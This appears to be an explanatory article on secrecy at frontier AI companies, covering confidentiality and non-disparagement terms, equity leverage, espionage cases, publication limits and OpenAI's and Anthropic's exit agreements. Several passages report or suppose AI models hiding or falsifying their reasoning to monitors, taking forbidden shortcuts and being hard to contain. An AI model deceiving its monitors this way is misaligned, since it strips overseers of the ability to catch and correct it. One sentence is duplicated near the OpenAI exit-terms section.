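# Secrecy inside AI companies: confidentiality agreements, code names and encrypted messaging

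## What AI companies keep secret and how they do it

AI companies restrict what their staff may reveal about models, research and internal decisions. These restrictions matter most at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Like other technology firms, these companies guard trade secrets, which are valuable because they are not generally known and which their owners take reasonable steps to protect. They also have information about whether systems that almost nobody outside has seen could cause serious harm. The same contracts and access rules often cover both kinds of information.

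Suppose an engineer is testing a model that her company has not yet released. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and staff read that reasoning to catch misbehavior. In several tests, she finds that the model took a forbidden shortcut but described a permitted one in its reasoning. She tells her manager, who thanks her, but the release date does not change. She wants a second opinion. May she ask a friend on another project who has no access to the model, a professor who studies this kind of failure, a board member, or a regulator?

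Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a deceptive version of it. Mills also reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can release such models safely. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company may hold back "even when it costs us". Outsiders cannot test the models, so they have little way to judge whether the employees or the spokespeople are right.

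Whom the engineer may tell depends partly on her employer's rules, which outsiders cannot always read either. For *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked five companies about their policies for staff who report wrongdoing. OpenAI supplied a public policy, Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but did not publish them, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. The law also gives her some protection. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at these companies, lists whistleblower protections under California and EU law. If a report qualifies as a protected disclosure, the law forbids retaliation for it, such as dismissal or loss of shares. It is much less clear whether a talk with the professor would qualify than whether a report to a regulator would.

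### The information at stake

Model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, are the most obvious thing to protect. Anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the model without the company's safeguards and without paying to train it. Training methods include the choice of data, the design of the model and the many small discoveries about what works. They are harder to protect because researchers who change jobs take that knowledge with them. Product plans, such as launch dates and prices, are ordinary business secrets that mostly lose their value on launch day.

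Foreign governments want some of this information. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) described how OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from the intelligence services to defend themselves. It quoted the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider, who said that spies now target big technology companies as they target countries. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reported that former employees were not surprised, and that some staff had raised concerns about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Those employees were asking for tighter protection, so staff do not always want less secrecy than management does.

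The remaining kinds of information bear more directly on danger. Safety test results show what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Incidents include thefts, security breaches and cases in which a model did something its developers had forbidden. Board decisions include the choice to release a model, or to keep using it internally, after someone has warned against it. Companies have commercial reasons for guarding these too. Outside evaluators are independent organizations that test a company's models or safeguards, usually under agreed confidentiality terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what these evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). The concern has some basis, since a detailed test report can reveal how a company built the model.

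Research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that companies use unreleased models in-house and in many cases have not deployed internal safeguards. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted the general point, telling Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". If that is right, many people who will never use a model have a stake in its test results.

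### Five means of control

Employees normally sign a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, before they start work. It forbids them to disclose specified non-public information. When an employee leaves, the company may offer her a second document containing a general release, in which she gives up legal claims against it. Companies use confidentiality agreements both to keep employees silent and to protect their trade secrets in court. A court will protect a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable steps to guard it, and a signed agreement is the standard evidence of those steps.

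A contract can deter leaks only by threatening consequences, so companies also restrict access. Under compartmentalization, each employee can see only the projects and information that their work requires. Few people can copy the model weights, and only a project's members can open its documents. This limits the damage that a spy or careless employee can do. It also means that when an engineer finds a fault in a model, a colleague on another project who might have seen the same fault in an earlier model cannot look at her results.

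Code names support that separation by labeling a project or model without revealing what it is. Staff can then book computing time or put a meeting in a shared calendar without telling everyone who reads the entry that a new model exists. The protection is weak because it fails as soon as somebody learns what the name refers to. Code names also make it harder for employees to raise concerns with outsiders, who cannot understand a complaint unless it explains the name and so discloses the secret.

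Messaging rules govern where employees may discuss work, and employers generally want those discussions on systems they can search and preserve. An actual or expected lawsuit or investigation can oblige them to issue a legal hold, which is an instruction to keep records. Apps such as Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, and they offer disappearing messages, which the app deletes after a set time. Employers distrust these apps because they put messages out of the company's reach, and groups that support whistleblowers recommend them for the same reason. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, accepts messages over Signal and asks staff who take its survey to use a personal device and a private network. Executives can also use Signal to avoid leaving a record.

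AI companies also enforce secrecy by investigating suspected leaks, and the usual penalty is dismissal. A company can check who opened a document, compare that list with what became public, and question the people on it. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The three deny wrongdoing (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). A dismissal also affects colleagues who were not accused, because those who cannot tell exactly which act broke the rules are likely to avoid anything close to it.

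### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

People often use "NDA" for two different promises. A confidentiality agreement protects a company's information, while a non-disparagement clause protects its reputation by forbidding criticism of the company, even when the criticism reveals no secret.

- "The company's next model finished training in June and will go on sale in September."
- "The safety report that the company published last month is careless work."

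A confidentiality agreement forbids employees from revealing non-public information, such as details of the next model, even if what they say contains no criticism and might please investors. Under a non-disparagement clause, they also can't criticize the company, even over a published safety report that anyone can check. An engineer who disclosed a non-public finding that makes the company look bad would break both promises.

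Confidentiality and non-disparagement promises need separate justifications. A company can defend confidentiality by pointing to a rival or a spy who would use the information. It can't defend a ban on opinions about published documents that way, because such a ban mainly spares the company embarrassment. Bullock and Arnold (2025) make this point about the exit terms that OpenAI gave departing staff until May 2024. Those terms would have indefinitely barred staff from criticizing the company, even on the basis of publicly known facts, under threat of losing vested equity.

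### Why shares give employers leverage

Companies usually grant shares that vest over several years, and vested equity is the part an employee has already earned. An engineer might receive $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, on top of an annual salary of $300,000. If she leaves after eighteen months, she keeps $1.5 million in shares and gives up $2.5 million, more than eight years of salary. Any employer that pays this way can make leaving expensive, but threatening to take the vested $1.5 million as well is a stronger threat, because she has already done the work for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI and declined to sign its non-disparagement agreement, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

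The sums have since grown. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, calculated that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million per person, when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reaches that total by counting every share under outstanding options and restricted stock units at the full offer price, without deducting what option holders must pay to buy theirs. Most employees hold less than the average, which is raised by at least 400 early hires who stood to be worth $100 million or more, but even a small fraction of $44 million would be far more than most salaries.

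The timing of stock sales adds to the pressure. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day and another 35 percent after the company announces its 2026 earnings. They have to wait longer to sell the other 55 percent. An employee who makes a danger public in the meantime may drive down the price of shares that she and her colleagues cannot yet sell, which can weigh on her even if no manager threatens her.

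Top researchers, however, are so hard to replace that they have "enormous leverage over their employers", according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), and some have negotiated favorable vesting schedules. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Companies' leverage over their staff is therefore uneven, and is probably strongest over someone a year or two into the job, with most of her shares unvested and no reputation to protect her.

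### From open publication to closed development

Many of these companies started as research groups that published their methods. OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", and said that it would share any patents with the world. For some years, its practice matched this. In a later mission statement, written when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI said that it published at leading machine learning conferences and gave away software tools.

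The first prominent exception came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generated coherent paragraphs of text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the trained model, its dataset and its training code because people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. The company released only a much smaller version and a technical paper. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work and that it was not sure the decision was right, but it wanted to allow time for discussion and set a date for reconsidering. It then published progressively larger versions, an approach called staged release. In May it published a model with 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and shared larger ones with selected partners. In November, nine months after the first announcement, it published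 the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, along with its code and weights.

OpenAI had disclosed GPT-2's size while withholding the model itself, but when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it sold access to the model and kept its size secret. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives exam scores and benchmark results at length, but no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. The report attributes these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason and that safety would become an important one as models grew more capable.

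By late 2026, companies were keeping whole models secret. According to Mills, OpenAI and Anthropic run systems internally that are far more powerful than anything they sell, and people at both companies have debated whether to keep future ones in-house for good. OpenAI still publishes research, and it uses a blog that opened with the post *Hello World* to share safety work too early or too narrow for a full paper. This fits the forecast in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce its traditional publishing and make sharing safety research more important, though the efforts to control what evaluators publish fit it less well.

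Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued against this secrecy in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public does not, and that broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". California and the EU now regulate part of what the signatories complained about. Their complaint does not rule out all secrecy, since few people would want the weights of a dangerous model on the open internet.

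Some restrictions protect information worth protecting and others keep people from learning of danger, and the two often have to be told apart within a single document. The engineer's test report may explain how her company trained the model, which a competitor could copy, and it also records that the model deceived its monitor. A regulator could learn about the deception without learning the training method, but only if someone at the company is free to separate the two.

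## Deciding what should be secret

A company has to decide what to protect before it drafts a contract or restricts access to a folder. Frontier AI companies have evidence that people try to steal their secrets. Their other reasons for secrecy, competition and the danger of spreading harmful methods, are easier to explain than to document.

### Spies and insiders

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. It was hidden in toilet paper, its contents were encrypted, and OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) takes these details from a criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. He was not authorized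 to attend meetings in the room, where people often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI told the FBI about the device and dismissed him, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*.

*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarized the alleged preparations. Alfozan had asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of senior staff. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife had asked how to build a "continuous audio recorder" and encrypt a memory card. On October 5, OpenAI's security staff found his bag with a second, similar recorder inside. According to a court filing cited in the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried in November, he had also looked up which OpenAI officials were likely to meet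 Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.

These are allegations, and the link to a foreign government is the weakest of them. Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026) reported that when the arrest became public, it was not clear what the device had recorded, if anything. Prosecutors said that the Saudi government had booked flights home for Alfozan, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail. On November 24 the judge nevertheless released him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. It is safer to conclude only that a recorder sat undetected for about two days in a room where executives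 discussed the company's most sensitive plans.

Other cases involve more ordinary theft. An earlier indictment, announced in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, charged Linwei Ding with four counts of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Prosecutors alleged that he was secretly working for two technology companies based in China at the time.

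OpenAI's staff had long thought the company was easy to steal from. Five people told Reuters that employees had taken their worries to senior leaders and the board, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Most of the company's code sat in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity once offered some protection, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that the repository doesn't contain the model weights and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict access controls. One of the sources said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

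Companies are also spending more on catching spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. The Financial Times report that Constantin summarized describes "internal risk" staff at Anthropic, recruited from the US intelligence community, who watch the company's own employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former head of the National Security Agency sits on OpenAI's board. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that people seek jobs there under false identities and that foreign states and competitors could pressure its staff.

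Hiring figures reflect what companies fear much more than how often anyone succeeds. Security reviews are a more direct measure. Reviewers placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, relaying a Financial Times story of December 2026. The reviewers also identified a potential exposure to catastrophic misuse.

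Espionage is a good reason for stronger security, but a weaker reason for strict limits on what employees may say. Confidentiality agreements don't bind outside hackers, and they are unlikely to stop an employee who is already willing to plant a recorder. Locked rooms and careful vetting address those threats directly. A company that cites espionage to stop an engineer from describing a safety problem to a regulator needs another argument, such as that the regulator can't keep the information safe.

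### Competitors and dangerous methods

Competition gives companies a simpler reason for secrecy. Suppose a company spends $300 million on computing to train a model, and a researcher then finds a way to prepare the data that gives the same result for $200 million. The finding may fit in a paragraph, and a competitor who reads it saves $100 million on its next similar model without paying for the failed experiments behind it. If every discovery leaked immediately, companies would have less reason to pay for the research. Most such advantages fade anyway, because competitors make the same discovery or hire someone who knows it. A restriction that makes sense this year may therefore protect nothing in three years.

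Companies can also argue that secrecy helps safety by protecting their lead over competitors. A developer that is six months ahead can spend three months on further tests and still launch first. If a competitor steals its methods, the developer loses that time and may feel pressure to launch early. The argument works only if the developer would use its lead for testing. Competition can also make companies unwilling to slow down, even to protect their own secrets. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne.

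Dangerous methods need separate treatment because the harm falls on people outside the company. Researchers might find a cheap way to strip the safeguards from a model, or a training recipe that makes a model much better at breaking into computer systems. Nobody can recall such a recipe once it is online, and someone with a fraction of a frontier company's budget might be able to follow it. OpenAI gave a similar reason for withholding GPT-2 in 2019, when it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive text. The argument has become stronger now that models can do far more.

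When information is dangerous, a company can justify sharing it with only a few people, and the danger sometimes determines who they should be. A company can keep a dangerous recipe off the internet and still tell officials that it exists and what it makes possible. Sometimes silence increases the danger. If a model can break into a widely used program, the people who maintain that program need to know enough to repair it.

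### Limits on publishing research

Reasons like these have changed how Google DeepMind publishes research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists there. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the main changes: "strategic" papers about generative AI are embargoed for six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserves publication. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017, and competitors including OpenAI built their products on it.

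A six-month embargo is fairly easy to defend because the company gets a head start on its own discovery and other scientists eventually get the paper. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the Financial Times also reported researchers' claims that the company had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, and work that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If the researchers are right, this is harder to defend, because the rules protected Google's reputation as well as its methods, and readers of the published papers saw a flattering selection of the results.

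Publication limits may also harm the company that imposes them. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned that DeepMind's limits would stifle AI innovation, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Fortune (August 2026) reported figures from Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers work, showing that DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, down from roughly 12. A quarter of those who had left in the previous year went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers suggested that the tighter publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, since Anthropic was growing quickly and its shares alone could have drawn people away. DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's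 request for comment.

### What outsiders do not learn

Withholding a paper deprives other scientists of a result, while silence about an unreleased model can leave the public unaware of a danger. Sources told Mills that the strongest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Researchers had not found a technical way to control the most advanced of them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, but others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

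The public has seen only the results of some of this work. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mills also reported that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders can check a proof line by line, but without access to the model they can't repeat the tests that would show whether it obeys instructions.

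Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. In reply, OpenAI cited its new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves", and that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

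Most of the employees were anonymous, and people with serious worries are more likely to call a reporter than people without them, so we can't infer from their account what the typical employee thinks. But senior people have publicly expressed some of the same concerns. Anthropic's head of alignment research quoted an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, warned that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. When executives and worried employees agree that the danger is real, outsiders have good reason to want to know the details.

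If the companies kept such models in-house permanently, the public could not misuse them, and outsiders could still benefit from their results in science and mathematics. But fewer people could find the models' faults, and those who could would be staff working under the strictest confidentiality terms.

### A three-question test

The following test is this reference's own device for judging a restriction, not a legal standard. It asks three questions about any piece of information:

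1. What harm follows if a rival learns it?
2. What harm follows if regulators or the public do not?
3. What is the smallest audience that would prevent the second harm?

"Rival" here includes a competitor, a foreign government or a criminal. The table gives typical answers for five items.

| Item | Harm if a rival learns it | Harm if regulators or the public do not | Smallest audience that would prevent the second harm |
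|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Severe. The rival can run the model without its safeguards, and nobody can undo the theft. | Little from lacking the numbers themselves. More from not knowing what the model can do or how well the company guards it. | Nobody outside needs a copy. A regulator and an outside evaluator need to know about its abilities and its security. |
| Training method | A competitor saves money and time. A few methods could help someone build a dangerous model. | Usually little, unless the method makes the model less safe or harder to monitor. | Usually nobody outside. An evaluator and a regulator if the method affects safety. |
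| Failed safety test | Little from the result. More from instructions for defeating a safeguard. | People rely on a faulty model, or its developer keeps using it internally without enough protection. | The board, a regulator and an evaluator who can repeat the test. Users too, if the model is already on sale. |
| Security incident | Attackers may exploit the weakness until the company repairs it. | Victims can't protect themselves, and other companies leave the same weakness open. | Victims, a regulator and companies with the same weakness at once. The public after the repair. |
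| Launch date | A competitor can time its own launch or change its prices. | Normally none. | Nobody before the launch. |

A company can justify keeping the weights of a frontier model almost entirely secret, although advocates of open models would object that independent researchers learn a great deal from studying weights directly. It has less reason to hide a failed safety test, because it can report the result without the sensitive details. "The model deceived its monitor in 12 of 200 tests" gives a competitor almost no help in training a better model. A list of the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard could help a criminal, so the company can reasonably show it to fewer people.

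Secrecy about a launch date can hide a decision that affects safety. If managers bring a launch forward by three weeks and cancel a safety test to meet the new date, the date is still a business secret, but the board and the regulator need to know about the canceled test.

Some of DeepMind's reported decisions are easier to justify than others. A six-month delay for a paper on faster training is easy to justify, since waiting would harm few people outside the company. Withholding evidence that Google's models perform worse is harder to justify, because publishing it would give a competitor an advertising point, but hiding it may lead customers to choose the wrong product. If a paper reveals an exploitable weakness in OpenAI's models, the smallest useful audience is OpenAI, which can repair it, so Google could send OpenAI the finding privately instead of publishing it.

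The result of the test depends heavily on who answers it. A company judges the harm of its own silence, and the executives who make that judgment may lose money if they call the harm severe. It would help if someone outside the product team wrote down the answers before the release decision, so that a board member could later compare them with what happened. This won't remove the bias, but it makes a convenient answer harder to revise afterward.

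Taken literally, the third question requires a company to tell enough people to prevent the harm. That answers another possible objection, that "smallest audience" invites the company to tell one quiet official and nobody else. If an audience lacks the staff to understand a warning or the power to act on it, the company has to tell more people. Sometimes only public pressure will change a decision, and then the smallest sufficient audience is the public.

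### When a trade secret is also a safety problem

The test is hardest to apply when a company can't easily separate the valuable part of a fact from the dangerous part. Suppose the engineer's company redesigns its next model to do more of its reasoning in internal calculations and less in written sentences. The new model answers 30 percent faster. To check whether staff can still catch misbehavior, the company plants 100 cases in which the model breaks a rule. Monitors who read the model's reasoning caught 90 of them with the old design, but they catch 55 with the new one.

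The company and the numbers are invented, but the concern is real. Mills reported that advanced models now reach complex conclusions while showing less of their work, and that some training practices make models faster and more capable but less safe. Mills did not trace the loss of visible reasoning to a particular design change. A company that found such a change would have strong commercial reasons not to announce it.

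Competitors would want to copy a change that makes answers 30 percent faster, so the company can reasonably call the design a trade secret. The same change has made monitors miss 45 of every 100 rule violations, up from ten. The company could try to publish both miss rates and keep the design private. Users and regulators would then know that the safeguard had become much weaker, and competitors still wouldn't know how to build the model.

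That compromise has two weaknesses. First, competitors who learn that a faster model also writes down less of its reasoning can guess what kind of change the company made. Making it work might still take them months, but they would know the effort was worthwhile. Second, a regulator who sees only the catch rates can't tell whether the company could restore the lost visibility by adjusting the design or would have to abandon it. Someone outside the company needs to understand the mechanism to answer that. An evaluator working under a confidentiality agreement could examine it and report the answer, provided the company doesn't redact the details the evaluator needs.

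Suppose that four other companies independently make the same change, and each treats it as a trade secret. Each knows that its own monitors have become less reliable, but not that the whole industry is losing the same safeguard. They can hardly agree to limit a practice that each is hiding from the rest. The people who need a warning include the competitors the first company wants to keep the design from. It could warn them that such designs make reasoning harder to monitor without explaining how to build one, but they would also learn from the warning that the design works.

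## Writing confidentiality and non-disparagement terms

Lawyers turn a company's decisions about what to protect into clauses, which an employee usually sees when she accepts the job, receives shares and leaves. When she is considering the job, she can turn it down and lose only the offer. By the time she leaves, she may have several years of pay at stake, so a company can most easily get a harsh promise from her then.

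### The hiring agreement

A new employee agrees to keep the company's secrets before seeing any of them, in exchange for the job. The confidentiality clause in the hiring agreement usually still applies after the employee leaves. The duty can cover a trade secret for as long as it remains secret, but a company can set a limit of a few years for less valuable information.

How much the clause covers depends on how the lawyers define the information. They could choose either of these invented versions:

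- "Employee will not disclose any information about the company's business that she learns during her employment."
- "Employee will not disclose model weights, source code, unpublished training methods, customer data or unannounced product plans."

A confidentiality clause that covers all company information applies to a training recipe, a failed safety test and the price of lunch in the cafeteria. Lawyers like this kind of clause because nobody can list in advance the secrets that a research company will discover. But employees can't tell from it which information the company most wants to protect, so they must guess or treat everything as forbidden. If the clause instead lists specific categories, such as training methods, an employee whose company's model fails a safety test can see that the clause covers how the model was trained but not the test result. A company that worries about gaps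 can add a general category, such as "other information that would help a competitor", which still leaves out most of what a regulator would want to know.

Some hiring agreements also contain a non-disparagement clause. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that staff at Google DeepMind in London signed one that lasts for life, many as a condition of employment. An employee can at least read such a clause and refuse the job before she has earned anything the company could threaten to take away. But she is agreeing not to criticize conduct that she doesn't know about and that may not have happened yet. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, knew "nothing" about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud computing contract with Israel, when she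 joined DeepMind in May 2023. Three years later, Nimbus was one of her main reasons for resigning.

### Equity documents

Share grants come with their own documents. Employees tend to read these for the number of shares, but the other terms can matter more. They may list the circumstances in which the company can take shares back or refuse to let the holder sell them. Such terms can bind an employee for as long as she holds the shares, often for years after she has left, and breaking them can cost her whatever the shares are worth by then.

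A private company can often block former employees from selling their shares. The shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so employees usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from staff and decides who may take part. A former employee whom the company leaves out still owns her shares but can't turn them into cash. A stock market listing weakens the company's control over sales. Once the waiting periods after Anthropic's listing end, its former staff should be able to sell through a broker, even if the company disapproves of them.

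A company can also use its equity documents to pressure employees into signing an exit agreement. OpenAI's documents required departing staff to sign a general release or lose their vested equity. A new employee who read this would expect to give up legal claims, such as one for an unpaid bonus. But the release that OpenAI gave departing staff also banned criticism. The earlier documents had not mentioned this ban, so staff learned of it too late to turn down the job.

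### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vox reporter Kelsey Piper made OpenAI's exit terms public in May 2024. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a description of the agreement by Piper, who had seen it. The agreement barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed was a violation. Employees who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

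OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to disparage the company since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post by outside critics who tried to track who was bound. Signers also promised not to take any other action that might damage the company's finances or reputation, and accepted unlimited personal liability for any such damage they later caused. Read literally, these terms could make a former researcher liable for advising a hospital to buy a competitor's model because she thought it was safer.

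The ban on mentioning the agreement made the other terms more effective. A departing employee could not safely ask former colleagues whether they had signed, or whether anyone had negotiated a milder version. The ban also misled outsiders. When a safety researcher left OpenAI and said nothing critical, a journalist or a member of Congress might reasonably have concluded that she had no complaint, because they had no way to know that she could lose her savings by making one.

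OpenAI gave departing employees little time to decide whether to sign. Its separation letter said that an employee with vested units, as OpenAI called its shares, had to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain such Units", according to Vox's second report as quoted in Hasnain's public reading log. But in two cases that Piper reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when former employees asked for more time to consult a lawyer. A week is a short time to find a lawyer who understands both employment law and the unusual equity of a private AI company.

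Within days of the first report, Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity, but said that he had not known about it and that it should never have been there. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company.

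 while running the company. He also said that he had not known about it.

The second Vox report, a few days later, cast doubt on Altman's statement that he had not known. According to Gizmodo's summary, the leaked documents suggested that he did know, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that used equity as leverage over former employees. Altman had signed the 2023 founding documents of the company that managed OpenAI's equity. Those documents gave the company broad power to take back units or stop people from selling them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition, but he told employees that the cancellation provision dated from 2019, that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

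Altman's account is possible, since a chief executive can approve and sign a long legal document without reading it closely. Kwon's is harder to believe, because the letter he signed stated the threat in one plain sentence. Either way, the provision stayed in place for about five years, and OpenAI apologized for it only after a reporter published the terms.

Later that month OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and it released them from the clause unless the company had also agreed not to criticize them. Whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the US securities regulator that summer. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how, in the week the "Right to Warn" letter appeared, a group that included Daniel Kokotajlo accused the company of using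 hardball tactics to keep workers quiet.

### What refusal could cost

Suppose an employee with $2 million in vested units, close to the sum that Kokotajlo reportedly risked, has a week to sign OpenAI's old exit agreement. She can't know how the company will react if she refuses, so she has to compare several outcomes.

| What happens | Her $2 million in units | What she may say |
|---|---|---|
| She signs and keeps quiet | She keeps it | No criticism for life |
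| She signs and later criticizes the company | She may lose it all and owe damages with no upper limit | She has broken the agreement |
| She refuses and the company cancels her units | She loses it all | She may criticize but not reveal secrets |
| She refuses and the company bars her from selling | She owns it on paper and can't spend it | She may criticize but not reveal secrets |
| She refuses and the company does nothing | She keeps it | She may criticize but not reveal secrets |

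If she puts the chance of cancellation at 10 percent, refusal costs her $200,000 on average, and at 50 percent it costs $1 million. These averages understate the problem for someone whose savings are mostly in these units, because she decides only once and may lose both her house deposit and her pension.

A ban on selling could also cost her money, even if the company could truthfully say that it never took back any units. If the price fell by 60 percent before the company let her into a tender offer, her $2 million in units would be worth $800,000, a loss of $1.2 million.

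Altman's statement implies that the outcome in the last row of the table would have happened. She could not have known that during her seven days, and the documents she had contradicted it.

It also matters what a departing employee receives for signing. Lawyers use the term "consideration" for what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. If an employer offers her $50,000 in new money for a non-disparagement promise, she gives up $50,000 by refusing. The OpenAI employee is offered her own units back instead of new money. Refusing could cost her 40 times as much, and the company pays nothing if she accepts.

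### Counting the people who were bound

Because signers could not mention the agreement, outsiders had to estimate how many people had signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted more than 500 former employees who might have signed, and only five who had publicly reported being released from it. It concluded that most departing employees had probably signed, given the money at stake.

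Subtracting five from 500 doesn't give the number of people who remained gagged. The 500 were people who left and may have faced the terms, and nobody outside OpenAI had a list of who signed. Some of them were never bound. Cullen O'Keefe, who left OpenAI around that time, said that he was under no non-disparagement obligation to the company. The figure of five counts only announcements, so it leaves out any former employee who received OpenAI's letter of release and didn't post about it.

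The count still shows how little the public could learn. OpenAI could have settled the matter without revealing any trade secrets by publishing how many people had signed, how many it had released from the terms and how many mutual clauses remained in force.

### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic faced a milder version of the same complaint in the summer of 2024, when a critic wrote that the company had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticize it or mention the promise. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, replied publicly that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied those terms to vested equity.

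McCandlish accepted that this routine use conflicted with the company's mission. He wrote that Anthropic had begun removing the terms from its standard agreements in June 2024 and that anyone who had agreed to them was free to say so. He acknowledged that some earlier agreements had been unclear on that point. He said the company would not enforce the old terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

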